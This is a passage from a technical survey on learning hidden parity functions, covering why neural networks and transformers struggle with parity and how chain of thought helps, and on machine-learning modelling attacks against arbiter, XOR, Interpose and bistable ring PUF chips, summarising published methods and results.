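$$a_1 + a_2 = 1,\quad a_2 + a_3 = 1,\quad a_3 + a_4 = 0,\quad a_4 = 1$$

Adding two examples modulo 2, labels included, gives another valid example. The fourth example gives $a_4 = 1$. Adding it to the third gives 0010→1, so $a_3 = 1$. Adding that to the second gives 0100→0, so $a_2 = 0$, and adding that to the first gives 1000→1, so $a_1 = 1$. The mask is 1011. This is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, done modulo 2.

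The attacker needs few examples. A wrong mask gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so it fits m random examples with probability $2^{-m}$. There are fewer than $2^n$ wrong masks, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below $2^{n-m}$. For a 128-bit mask, 138 examples bring this below one in a thousand. Elimination then takes on the order of $128^3$, or two million, bit operations, while a blind search has $2^{128}$ masks to try. The attacker recovers the function exactly, provided every label is correct, because elimination adds examples together and their errors accumulate.

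### Learners that work from averages

A neural network usually learns by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that most reduces its average error on the data. Like most machine learning methods, gradient descent does not add examples to each other. Michael Kearns's statistical-query model (1998) covers this style of learning. In this model, the learner chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label and receives the average of φ over all inputs, to within a tolerance τ, but never sees an individual example.

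Such a learner can barely detect parity. With bits and labels written as +1 and −1, the parity of a set S of bits is the product $p_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if their masks differ in only one bit. A learner that has guessed 19 of 20 mask bits correctly therefore gets the same average score as one that has guessed all of them wrong, so the score doesn't improve as the guess gets closer to the correct mask.

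The same fact limits every possible query. Since y is always +1 or −1, any φ with values between −1 and 1 splits into a part that ignores the label and a part of the form y·g(x). Only the second part depends on the secret, through the average of $g(x)\,p_S(x)$. Because the parities are orthogonal (the product of any two different ones averages to zero), these averages obey

$$\sum_S \big(\mathbb{E}[\,g(x)\,p_S(x)\,]\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}[\,g(x)^2\,] \le 1$$

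So at most $1/\tau^2$ masks can shift the answer by more than τ. With 128 bits and a tolerance of about one in a million ($2^{-20}$), a query can test for at most $2^{40}$ of the $2^{128}$ masks. The learner may receive the same uninformative answer for all the others, so it needs about $2^{88}$ queries to cover every mask. This limit doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, because that method uses the examples one by one.

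This argument leaves two gaps in explaining why neural networks fail on parity, which Shoshani and Shamir (2025) try to close in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. First, the argument assumes that an adversary may choose the errors within the tolerance, while real gradient descent gets exact or randomly perturbed averages. Second, it shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, but in practice networks fail even on the parity of all the input bits, which involves no secret subset.

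A network with one hidden layer can compute a parity of |S| bits exactly with |S| + 1 hidden units. Shoshani and Shamir proved that training such a network by gradient descent with random noise, starting from ordinary random weights, still takes a number of steps exponential in |S| to make any real progress. The gradient for each hidden unit depends on the correlation between the parity and a linear threshold function, and for random weights the average square of that correlation is below $6e^{-|S|/4}$. The training signal is so weak that the weights drift at random. The constants in the theorem are loose. With noise of unit variance and enough hidden units to compute the parity, the theorem applies only to parities of more than a thousand bits, while experimenters see failures at much smaller sizes.

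The main obstacle is flatness, rather than false solutions where training gets stuck. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines a tree-shaped model that can represent the parity of all n bits and has, roughly speaking, no dead ends, so a downhill path always exists. But from a point where the model has half learned the parity, any such path has order at least n/2, meaning that the error at first falls no faster than the (n/2)-th power of the distance travelled. For large n, this slope is too flat for training to follow.

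*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after a few examples at a time, can still learn parities in polynomial time if someone carefully sets up the network in advance, without knowing the mask. Shoshani and Shamir explain that such a network imitates a general-purpose computer, so it can run Gaussian elimination. The construction is contrived, but it exists, so any claim that neural networks cannot learn parity must be limited to particular networks and starting weights.

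### Networks on small parities

Ordinary networks can learn parities of a few bits hidden among many. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 configurations of small networks on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, using batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples per step. For every combination of these settings, at least 5 of 25 random trials reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. They got similar results from a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but only with batches of at least 16.

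The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, where k is the number of bits in the parity. This is close to the limit for statistical-query learners. In a million trials, no network finished early by luck, so the networks were not searching at random. Barak and colleagues traced their success to a slight difference in the gradient between relevant and irrelevant bits, which training slowly amplifies.

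This progress doesn't show in the accuracy. A typical network did no better than guessing for most of training, and then its error suddenly dropped to zero. Someone who tested a secret function by training a network on it and stopped before that drop would have concluded that the function was unlearnable.

Other methods find these secrets easily. There are only 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits from 30, so a program can try them all in a moment, and Gaussian elimination needs about 40 examples. The networks used up to 100,000 examples with the smallest batches and up to 100 million with the largest. Later experiments use secrets in the same range. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which proposes a faster training method, uses 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. The last of these has the most candidates, at 230,300.

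Larger parities quickly become impractical for these networks to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that standard fully connected networks of limited size need at least on the order of $d^{k-1}$ steps to learn a parity of k bits out of d. For 10 bits out of 100, that is $10^{18}$ steps, while Gaussian elimination recovers the same secret from about 110 examples.

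### Why transformers avoid parity

Transformers are particularly biased against parity, and researchers describe this bias using sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit flips that would change the output. Parity of all N bits has sensitivity N at every input. The majority function, which reports whether more than half of the bits are 1, has sensitivity 0 at most inputs, because one flip changes the output only when the count is nearly tied.

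*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the problem to the architecture. A transformer combines information from different positions by weighted averaging, so changing one bit in a long input of N bits usually shifts the result by only about 1/N. Layer normalization can magnify this shift by dividing by a very small number, which is why some transformers can compute parity. But these transformers are brittle. A tiny change to their weights makes them compute a different and much less sensitive function, so gradient descent has to find an extremely small region of weight space.

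Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, strengthened this result. For a transformer with L layers of width D and randomly chosen weights, they proved that with probability 1, once the input length N is large enough, at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

inputs have sensitivity 0. Parity has no such inputs, so random weights almost surely miss it. In their experiments the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training, and transformers trained on parity failed while those trained on majority succeeded.

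The theorem holds only for sufficiently long inputs. It also rules out learning the function that repeats the first input bit, which has sensitivity 1 everywhere. Yet Kövér and colleagues' own transformers learned this function reliably at moderate lengths. So a defender can't use the theorem to certify that a function on, say, 64 bits is safe even from transformers.

Researchers also disagree about whether sensitivity is the right measure. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) objects that average sensitivity is hard to extend beyond yes-or-no inputs and does not match the behaviour of large language models, in which the first and last words have the most influence. But a bias toward low sensitivity can have practical effects. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports tests of transformers on 3,200 random functions of a few bits, with errors in the inputs. The best predictor from corrupted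 inputs is usually less sensitive than the true function, and transformers tended to be worse at recovering the true function when this gap was wider.

Recurrent networks have a different bias from transformers. They read the input one bit at a time and keep a running state, and parity needs only one bit of state. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks fit parity easily and extend it correctly to longer inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compares the two architectures before training. There are $2^{32}$ functions on five-bit strings, but parity takes up a significant share of the parameter space of recurrent networks. Random transformers, even with 12 layers, leaned far more towards low sensitivity than recurrent networks with one layer. Because of this difference in bias, a defender who tested parity only against transformers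 would not know how well it resists recurrent networks.

### What intermediate steps change

A transformer does much better on parity when it can write down intermediate results, a technique called chain of thought. The parity of k bits can be computed as a series of k − 1 two-bit parities. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) arranges these as a tree, combining the bits in pairs and then the results in pairs, and trains the model on every step. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves that a transformer can carry out such a step-by-step computation for any set of up to half the input bits.

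The steps make the learning problem far smaller. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose 50 bits out of 100, but a learner given the partial results only has to find which two earlier entries produced each one, from at most about 11,000 pairs. Hahn and Rofin found that the brittleness of parity also disappears when the transformer has a scratchpad.

Experiments support this. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes a transformer trained on step-by-step solutions to parities of 50, 75 and 90 bits out of 100. The number of examples needed for 95% accuracy hardly depended on the size of the parity when every training sequence took the bits in the same order, but grew almost in proportion to it when each sequence took them in a random order. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) derives upper bounds on the error of an idealized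 learner that prefers solutions that still work after small changes to the weights. For parity, the bound grows linearly with the number of bits if the model writes out its steps and exponentially if it doesn't. Because it is only an upper bound, the exponential growth doesn't prove that learning without steps must fail.

A model may not need to keep writing out the partial results. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the training sequences at first contain all the partial results, and later stages replace more and more of them with blanks, so the model must compute them internally. The training runs took 2,000 steps, with 500 sequences per step. The finished network answers directly, even though training it on direct answers from the start usually fails.

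All these training methods need someone to supply correct partial results, which an attacker who has only inputs and final outputs can't compute without the mask. A device that leaked even one partial result would make the remaining problem easier. In an example from *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, a three-bit parity becomes a two-bit one when the learner already has one intermediate bit. If the outputs are error-free, though, the attacker can recover the mask with a few lines of code for Gaussian elimination, without a leak or a transformer.

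## Arbiter circuits that identify chips

An attacker trying to learn a parity function has to find its hidden mask. Parities also make the answers of arbiter circuits look complicated, but those parities are part of the public design, so an attacker can compute them.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose responses to inputs, called challenges, depend on manufacturing variations and so identify one chip. The owner records some challenges and responses before handing the chip out, and later checks that it still gives the same responses. The chip doesn't have to store a key that a thief could read. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) sets out three requirements for a "strong" PUF, which has a huge number of possible challenges. Nobody should be able to build a copy, read out all the responses within days or weeks, or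 predict the response to a new random challenge from the responses already seen, but arbiter PUFs turned out to be predictable.

### A race between two signals

An arbiter PUF sends a signal down two tracks at once, through a chain of n stages. Each stage contains two multiplexers (switches that pass on one of two inputs), and one bit of the challenge controls both. If the bit is 0, the two signals stay on their tracks, and if it is 1, they swap. At the end, a flip-flop outputs 1 if the signal on the top track arrives first and 0 if the other does (*A novel reliability attack of Physical Unclonable Functions*, 2024). Both tracks have the same design, so tiny manufacturing differences determine which signal arrives first.

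Let $D_i$ be the lead of the top signal after stage i. If the signals go straight on, stage i adds some amount $s_i$ to the lead. If they cross, the leader changes tracks, so the lead changes sign before the stage adds a different amount $t_i$:

$$D_i = D_{i-1} + s_i \;\text{ if } c_i = 0, \qquad D_i = -D_{i-1} + t_i \;\text{ if } c_i = 1$$

Write $a_i = (s_i - t_i)/2$ and $b_i = (s_i + t_i)/2$, and one formula covers both cases:

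$$D_i = (1-2c_i)(D_{i-1} + a_i) + b_i$$

Substituting each stage into the next gives the final lead:

$$D_n = w_1\Phi_1 + \dots + w_n\Phi_n + w_{n+1}, \qquad \Phi_i = \prod_{j=i}^{n}(1-2c_j)$$

Here $w_1 = a_1$, $w_{n+1} = b_n$, and each weight in between is $a_i + b_{i-1}$. The feature $\Phi_i$ is 1 if an even number of the bits from $c_i$ onward are 1, and −1 otherwise. It depends on this parity because each later crossing reverses the lead built up so far. The response is therefore a linear threshold function of the features.

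For the challenge 0110, the factors $1-2c_j$ are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Multiplying from the right gives $\Phi_4 = 1$, $\Phi_3 = -1$, $\Phi_2 = 1$ and $\Phi_1 = 1$, so the features are (1, 1, −1, 1), plus a constant 1 for the last weight. If a chip has the weights 0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the lead is 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.5, and the response is 0. Changing the last challenge bit to get 0111 flips the sign of all four features, so the lead becomes 0.7 and the response becomes 1.

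In a 64-stage chip with random weights of similar size, changing one randomly chosen challenge bit changes the response half the time on average, because it reverses every feature up to that position. Reversing one randomly chosen feature changes the response only about 8% of the time. A linear learner working on the raw challenge bits can use only one feature directly, $\Phi_n$, because all the others are parities of two or more bits. Predicting from $\Phi_n$ alone is right about 55% of the time, so a defender who ran only that test might conclude that the chip was nearly random.

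An attacker who knows the design can convert every challenge to features before training begins, and so has no reason to work on the raw bits. Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Splitting the Interpose PUF* that this conversion is one-to-one and does not depend on the chip's manufacturing variations.

### Learning one chain

Rührmair and his colleagues trained logistic regression on the features. Logistic regression treats the response as a coin toss whose bias depends on the weighted sum, and adjusts the weights to make the observed responses as likely as possible. On one core of a PC worth less than 1,000 euros, it reached 95% accuracy for a simulated 64-stage chip from 640 challenge-response pairs in 0.01 seconds, 99% from 2,555 pairs in 0.13 seconds and 99.9% from 18,050 pairs in 0.6 seconds. Real chips of this size are only about 95% consistent when temperature and voltage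 vary.

The number of pairs grew in proportion to the number of stages. For an error rate ε, the team's rule of thumb is

$$N \approx 0.5\,\frac{n+1}{\epsilon}$$

Most strong PUFs answer a few million challenges per second, so an attacker holding the chip can collect enough challenge-response pairs in milliseconds. Attacks also work on manufactured chips. *Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs* reports a 90% accurate model of a 64-stage chip from 500 pairs.

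Such a chip takes $2^{64}$ bits to describe as a table of responses, but only 1,040 bits as 65 weights of 16 bits each. For a description of that length, the Occam bound is about 72,500 examples at 1% error. Logistic regression needed far fewer, and its search was also easy in this representation because there were no false solutions to get stuck in.

### Several chains and an XOR

Designers responded by running k chains on the same challenge and releasing only the XOR of their responses, which is 1 if an odd number of chains output 1. According to *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels*, when the first modelling attacks appeared in 2004, people thought simple non-linear elements like this XOR would stop them.

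There was a good reason to think so. If responses are +1 or −1, XOR becomes multiplication, and the output is the sign of a product of k weighted sums, each with n + 1 terms. Expanding the product gives a single weighted sum with $(n+1)^k$ terms, or about 17.9 million for n = 64 and k = 4.

Many of these dimensions are duplicates. All the chains receive the same challenge, and a feature multiplied by itself is always 1. Rührmair and colleagues count the different products that remain:

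$$d = \binom{n+1}{k} + \binom{n+1}{k-2} + \binom{n+1}{k-4} + \dots$$

For 64 stages and four chains, d is 679,121. But the chains themselves have only 4 × 65 = 260 weights. The team therefore left the product as it was and used logistic regression to fit the 260 weights directly. They obtained these results at 99% accuracy:

| Stages | Chains | Challenge-response pairs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
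| 64 | 4 | 12,000 | 3 min 42 s |
| 64 | 5 | 80,000 | 2 h 8 min |
| 64 | 6 | 200,000 | 31 h |
| 128 | 4 | 24,000 | 2 h 52 min |
| 128 | 5 | 500,000 | 16 h 36 min |

The defence had some effect, because finding weights that fit a product is harder than finding weights that fit a sum. Training can get stuck in a poor solution and have to restart from new random weights. The expected number of restarts grows roughly as d divided by the number of pairs. Going from four chains to eight only doubles the number of weights, from 260 to 520, but it raises d from 679,121 to about 5.1 billion. The size of the linear representation therefore predicts the data an attacker needs poorly, but it is a better predictor of this particular attack's computing time.

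Rührmair and colleagues draw a related lesson about entropy, the amount of randomness inside the chip. Eight XORed chains of 256 stages contain as much entropy as one chain of 2,048 stages. By the rule of thumb above, an attacker with about 102,000 pairs could break the single chain at 99% accuracy. The team's attacks could not break eight XORed chains of 512 stages, a size that manufacturers could build.

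Another version of the circuit, called "lightweight", feeds each chain a different scrambled challenge. This raised the training time for five 128-stage chains from under 17 hours to 267 days. In feed-forward designs, an early race sets some of the later switches. Logistic regression failed on all but simple cases of these designs, because models of these circuits have no usable gradient. An evolutionary search, which needs no gradient, modelled a 128-stage circuit with eight feed-forward loops at 99% accuracy from 50,000 pairs.

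A designer can't keep adding chains, because one unstable chain makes the whole XOR unstable. In later simulations from *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a 15-chain XOR was only 66% reliable at a noise level where a single chain was 97% reliable. Adding stages doesn't have this drawback, but it raises the attacker's effort only polynomially.

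### Four bounds and their assumptions

Ganji, Amir and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning-based Adversary Modeling for Hardware Systems*, collected upper bounds on the number of pairs an attacker needs for an XOR arbiter PUF. Up to constant factors, they are:

| Setting | Pairs that suffice | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | $\dfrac{(n+1)^k}{\epsilon^3} + \dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$ | Random examples from any distribution; one particular algorithm |
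| Algorithm-independent | $\dfrac{k(n+1)(1+\ln(kn+k))\ln(1/\epsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$ | Uniformly random challenges; no limit on computing time |
| Low-degree Fourier | $n^{k^2/\epsilon^2}\,\ln(1/\delta)$ | Uniformly random challenges; any form of answer |
| Membership queries | Polynomial in n, k, 1/ε and log(1/δ) | The attacker chooses challenges; about log n chains |

The Perceptron algorithm corrects its weights after each mistake. Its bound contains $(n+1)^k$ because it works in the multiplied-out representation. For a chip with four 64-stage chains and ε = δ = 0.01, this bound is about 18 trillion pairs. The algorithm-independent formula gives about 786,000 for the same chip, and Rührmair and colleagues needed 12,000.

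Ganji and colleagues report that designers have used the Perceptron bound to develop new PUFs. Like the Occam bound, the Perceptron bound can't show that an attacker with fewer pairs will fail. The algorithm-independent bound depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of a given kind can label in every possible way. It doesn't include the computation needed to find a function that fits.

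The low-degree Fourier algorithm writes the secret function as a weighted sum of parities:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f(S)\, p_S(x)$$

The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the average of $f(x)\,p_S(x)$ over uniformly random inputs. The learner estimates the coefficients for all sets of up to m bits, ignores the rest and outputs the sign of the sum. Because it works from averages, it can tolerate some wrong responses. It suits functions whose output rarely changes when the input changes slightly, but it fails on a parity of more than m bits, because the only non-zero coefficient is one it ignores.

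Noise sensitivity measures this property. The noise sensitivity of f is the probability that its output changes when each input bit is flipped independently with probability ε. It is at most of order √ε for a linear threshold function, and at most of order k√ε for any combination of k such functions. Ganji and colleagues conclude that sets of up to about $m = 2.32\,k^2/\epsilon^2$ bits are enough.

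This holds when the inputs are the features. When they are the raw challenge bits, flipping one bit changes the response of a single chain half the time on average, so the same chip has high noise sensitivity.

The Fourier bound is also far too loose for practical sizes. One chain at 10% error gives m = 232, but a 64-stage chip has only 64 features, and estimating every coefficient would mean handling $2^{64}$ of them. The bound is polynomial in n only if k and ε stay fixed. Ganji and colleagues put the limit for this algorithm at roughly k = √ln n, which is about 2 for 64 stages. Logistic regression had worked on chips with more chains than that ten years earlier.

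### A gap in the membership-query proof

The last row of the table comes from their Corollary 2, which shows that an attacker who chooses the challenges can learn an XOR of log n chains in polynomial time. Threshold functions have low noise sensitivity, which together with a theorem of Jean Bourgain implies that every chain is close to a junta, a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. The number of these inputs is of order $\epsilon^{-3/2}$, regardless of the chain's length. A function of r inputs is an XOR of at most $2^r$ AND terms, so the XOR of k chains is close to a short polynomial modulo 2, which a known algorithm can learn from membership queries.

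The majority function contradicts the junta step. It is a linear threshold function with equal weights, and no few inputs determine it. Someone who sees only r of its n inputs can do no better than take the majority of those r. For large n and r, the normal approximation gives the probability that this guess is right:

$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{r/n}$$

The probability is two thirds with 16 of 64 inputs. To reach 99%, r must be at least 99.9% of n. If r stays fixed while n grows, the probability falls towards one half.

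Bourgain's theorem doesn't apply here because it needs noise sensitivity to shrink slightly faster than √ε. The noise sensitivity of every threshold function shrinks at least as fast as √ε, but for majority it shrinks at exactly that rate.

Real chips have unequal weights, which helps a predictor that uses only the largest ones, but it still needs most of them to be highly accurate. If the weights follow a normal distribution, as simulations usually assume, the 16 largest of 64 give about 82% accuracy. A predictor needs about 56 of the 64 for 99%, and this proportion stays the same as the chain gets longer.

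Even if the junta step were valid, the bound would not be polynomial in 1/ε, because the number of terms grows exponentially in 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, $\epsilon^{-3/2}$ is 1,000, which is more inputs than the chip has. The polynomial-learning algorithm also needs exact answers about the polynomial, but a chip that is only close to the polynomial would answer some queries differently. Corollary 2 may still be true, but this proof doesn't establish it.

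### Measuring how close the race was

In practice, choosing the challenges helps the attacker a great deal. A chain gives inconsistent responses when its two signals arrive almost together, because slight electrical noise can then change which one arrives first. In 2015 Georg Becker used this inconsistency to attack XOR arbiter PUFs by sending each challenge several times and recording how often the response changed.

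The XOR combines the chains' responses by multiplication, so the output doesn't reveal any single chain's response. But the output becomes unstable whenever any one chain is close to a tie, so each chain's margin $|D_n|$ is correlated with the measured reliability of the whole circuit. Becker used an evolutionary search to look for a single set of chain weights whose predicted reliability matched the measurements. Each run tends to settle on one chain, and repeated runs eventually find them all. According to Sayadi and colleagues, he modelled the chains of a 16-chain, 128-bit PUF with 98.7% to 99.6% accuracy from 500,000 challenges, and each run took about 94 minutes.

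A designer can block this attack by taking a majority vote over repeated races inside each chain, which makes the responses as reliable as desired but slower. An interface that refuses to answer the same challenge twice also blocks it. Sayadi and colleagues get around both defences by comparing the response to a random challenge with the responses to 16 neighbours, each of which differs from it in one feature. (Reversing one feature usually means changing two adjacent challenge bits.) If many of the neighbours give a different response, some chain was probably close to a tie. This gives the attacker the same kind of information without any noise.

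For 16 perfectly reliable 64-stage chains, the attack used 500,000 groups of 17 challenges and modelled the individual chains with 93.6% to 94.8% accuracy. Sayadi and colleagues call this a practical success, but prediction of the final response would be much worse. If 16 chain models are each right 94% of the time and err independently, their XOR is right with probability

$$\frac{1 + 0.88^{16}}{2} \approx 0.56$$

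The evidence for ten chains is stronger. An attack that combined the neighbour comparisons with logistic regression predicted the output of a noise-free ten-chain PUF with 93% accuracy, using 200,000 groups, or 3.4 million pairs. With as many random pairs and no neighbour information, the same kind of attack reached only 50.3%. Both tests used the same secret function and number of pairs, so the higher accuracy came from the structure of the chosen challenges.

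An interface could refuse neighbours as well as repeats, but the chip would then use up its challenges much faster. After every answer, the interface would have to block the 64 challenges that reverse one of the 64 features and the 2,016 that reverse two, since the attack also works with two.

### The Interpose PUF

In the Interpose PUF, which Phuong Ha Nguyen and colleagues published in 2019, an upper XOR arbiter PUF computes one bit from the challenge. The circuit inserts this bit into the middle of the same challenge and passes the result to a lower XOR arbiter PUF. Only the lower PUF's response leaves the chip, so the attacker doesn't see the inserted bit. Logistic regression that ignores or guesses this bit reaches at most 75% accuracy. The hidden bit also defeated Becker's attack in its original form.

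Nguyen's team compared a design with $k_{up}$ upper and $k_{down}$ lower chains to an XOR arbiter PUF of $k_{down} + k_{up}/2$ chains, and argued that logistic regression on the whole circuit could not succeed. Wisiol and colleagues found that the argument was correct for that attack, but that an attacker could split the circuit and use logistic regression on the parts.

Their attack first trains a model of the lower layer using random guesses for the hidden bit. Aghaie and Moradi (2021), in *Inconsistency of Simulation and Practice in Delay-based Strong PUFs*, explain that 65% accuracy is enough at this stage. The attacker then runs this rough model with the hidden bit set to 0 and to 1. If only one value reproduces the chip's actual response, that value is probably the upper layer's output, so the attacker uses it as a label to train a model of the upper layer. This second model gives better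 guesses for the hidden bit, which the attacker uses to retrain the lower-layer model. The attacker can then repeat the cycle.

Against this method, an Interpose PUF is about as secure as an XOR arbiter PUF with the larger of $k_{up}$ and $k_{down}$ chains. A design with eight upper and eight lower chains is therefore about as secure as an XOR arbiter PUF with 8 chains, rather than 12. Wisiol and colleagues modelled simulated 64-bit designs of that size with over 95% accuracy, using up to 300 million challenge-response pairs. A design with one upper and nine lower chains took up to 750 million pairs. These hardest cases took one to eight weeks on an eight-core machine, but a chip that answers a million challenges per second would produce the larger data set in 12.5 minutes.

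Later attacks used other information or other learners. Johannes Tobisch and colleagues revived reliability attacks by combining them with logistic regression. Sayadi and colleagues replaced the reliability measurements in that attack with neighbour comparisons and reached 91.3% on a noise-free design with one upper and ten lower chains, using about 13.6 million chosen pairs. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* reports attacks on XOR, feed-forward and Interpose PUFs that used an order of magnitude fewer pairs than earlier attacks, on simulated and silicon data.

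Simulations can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Aghaie and Moradi placed more than 1,000 Interpose PUFs on 100 programmable chips and found that the splitting attack failed even on small designs if the responses were slightly biased towards 0 or 1. Adjusting the attack recovered some of the lost accuracy. The bias was an implementation defect (it is hard to lay out the two tracks symmetrically on such chips), and people had expected such defects to help attackers. However, the chips' responses also resembled each other more than fingerprints should, a second defect that weakens the defence.

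### Recent designs and a test without a learner

Several designers still support security claims by listing learners that failed. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) rates its reconfigurable circuit as highly resistant because the tested models scored 100% on their training data but only 50% to 53% on new challenges. The models had memorized the examples without finding a rule, but another representation might reveal one. A linear learner on the raw bits of a plain arbiter PUF can score nearly as badly. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting the fewest challenge-response pairs an attack needs to reach a chosen accuracy, since attacks on two designs may reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of data. This number is more informative, but it still depends on the learner.

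Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, try to test security without relying on a particular learner. They argue that a new design can seem secure because nobody has adapted an attack to it yet, and cite a feed-forward design from 2020 that nobody broke until 2024. Their method simulates at least a million random chips of a given design and groups those that give identical responses to the challenges an attacker has seen. It then measures how strongly the chips within each group agree on new challenges. For a three-stage arbiter PUF, three known responses let the attacker predict the fourth with probability of about 0.7.

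This limits what any learner can infer about chips that match the simulation, but it doesn't scale to real attacks, which use hundreds to millions of challenge-response pairs. Two random 64-stage chips rarely agree on more than a few dozen responses, so even a million simulated chips soon leave no groups with matching responses to compare. With as much data as real attackers have, the responses may determine the chip almost completely, and then only the difficulty of the attacker's computation can protect it.

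### Many chains and limited access

XOR arbiter PUFs are most secure when the attacker has few challenge-response pairs and cannot choose the challenges. A "lockdown" protocol removes the open interface and limits how many pairs the chip ever releases. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) reports that with this protection and a limit of 100 million pairs, no attack published by then had broken a 64-stage PUF with more than nine chains. Attacks on nine or fewer chains reached about 98% accuracy. The chosen-challenge attack on ten chains doesn't contradict this result, because it needs the open interface. Internal majority votes can keep such a design reliable despite its many chains. But the evidence for its security consists of failed attacks, and nobody has proved that random pairs are useless to every efficient learner.

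Designers can also withhold the raw responses. *InterPUF* (2026) first replaces the challenge bits with parities of several bits, using a random but invertible map. An attacker who knows the map can apply it as easily as the original change of features. The design then releases only processed tokens. The paper attributes the low attack accuracy in this mode to the interface rather than to limits of the modelling methods.

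In a controlled PUF, the chip passes its responses through a one-way hash function before releasing them. Rührmair and colleagues accept that this stops modelling attacks by anyone who can't probe the signals inside the chip. The chip must correct every error in its responses before hashing them, because a single wrong bit would change the whole hash. The hash function protects the PUF against modelling, just as a lattice problem protects lattice-based PUFs, but the arbiter chains can be as easy to learn as they were without the hash.

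## Security tests misled by the learner they used

Logistic regression breaks an arbiter chain because the attacker knows the chain's formula. Nobody has an exact formula for the 2011 bistable ring PUF, and its designers cited the complexity of its responses as a reason to think it promising. Anyone testing such a chip has to guess a representation, and if the guess is poor, the learner may fail no matter how weak the chip is.

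### A ring with two resting states

A bistable ring is a circle of an even number of stages. Each stage has two NOR gates, which output 1 only when both inputs are 0, and one challenge bit selects which of the two joins the ring. While a reset signal is 1, every gate outputs 0. When the signal drops to 0, the selected gates act as inverters. Each gate's output must then differ from its neighbours', so only the patterns 0101… and 1010… are stable. The ring settles into one of them, and the chip reads its response from a fixed point in the ring. With 64 stages, the challenge selects one of $2^{64}$ slightly different rings.

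Tiny differences between the gates decide which pattern wins. In the simplest model, each selected gate pulls the ring towards one pattern with a fixed strength, and the ring follows the total. If the two gates of stage i pull with strengths $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the challenge bit $c_i$ is +1 or −1, the total is

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i+v_i}{2} + \sum_i \frac{u_i-v_i}{2}\,c_i$$

The response is then a linear threshold function of the raw challenge bits, without the parities used to model the arbiter PUF. The model can't be exact, since real rings may oscillate before settling, and for some challenges they never settle.

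It is still close enough for an attack. Yamamoto, Takenaka and colleagues carried out the first outside evaluation in *Security Evaluation of Bistable Ring PUFs on FPGAs*, using methods adapted from the analysis of ciphers. In *Evaluation of Bistable Ring PUFs Using Single Layer Neural Networks*, Schuster and Hesselbarth (2014) analysed a ring with a single-layer network, which computes little more than a weighted sum. Xu, Rührmair and colleagues (2015) also modelled the rings successfully in *Security Evaluation and Enhancement of Bistable Ring PUFs*. But Ganji and colleagues (2020) reported that the accuracy of the threshold models levelled off at about 95% and did not rise with more data. A defender could easily mistake the remaining 5% for unpredictability built into the chip.

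### 93.69% accuracy and a distance of 50%

Ganji and colleagues suspected that the representation was at fault and checked this in two ways. The first check used Chow parameters, which are a function's average output and its correlation with each input bit. These n + 1 numbers determine a threshold function. From estimates of them, an algorithm can build a threshold function f′ that should match the chip almost everywhere, provided the chip really is a threshold function. The team built f′ for rings on a programmable chip, trained a Perceptron on the responses of f′, and compared its predictions with more than 30,000 real responses per ring:

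| Examples | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.93% | 91.52% | 92.55% |
| 2,500 | 81.02% | 92.04% | 93.80% |
| 5,000 | 84.94% | 91.45% | 93.57% |
| 10,000 | 88.65% | 91.85% | 93.69% |

For 64 bits, increasing the data from 2,500 to 10,000 examples left the error at 6.3%. By the rule of thumb for single arbiter chains, 10,000 examples of a true 64-bit threshold function should reduce the error to about 0.3%. Estimating Chow parameters uses data less efficiently than logistic regression, but that would only slow the improvement, not stop it. So the ring is probably not an exact threshold function. The 16-bit results don't show a ceiling, because accuracy still rose by 3.7 points with the last increase in data.

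The second check was a halfspace test. Halfspace is another name for a linear threshold function, and the distance between two functions is the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. The test, by Kevin Matulef and colleagues, relies partly on a function's degree-one weight, which is the sum of its squared correlations with the single input bits. With bits and outputs written as +1 and −1, a program can estimate this from pairs of random inputs x and y, without learning the function:

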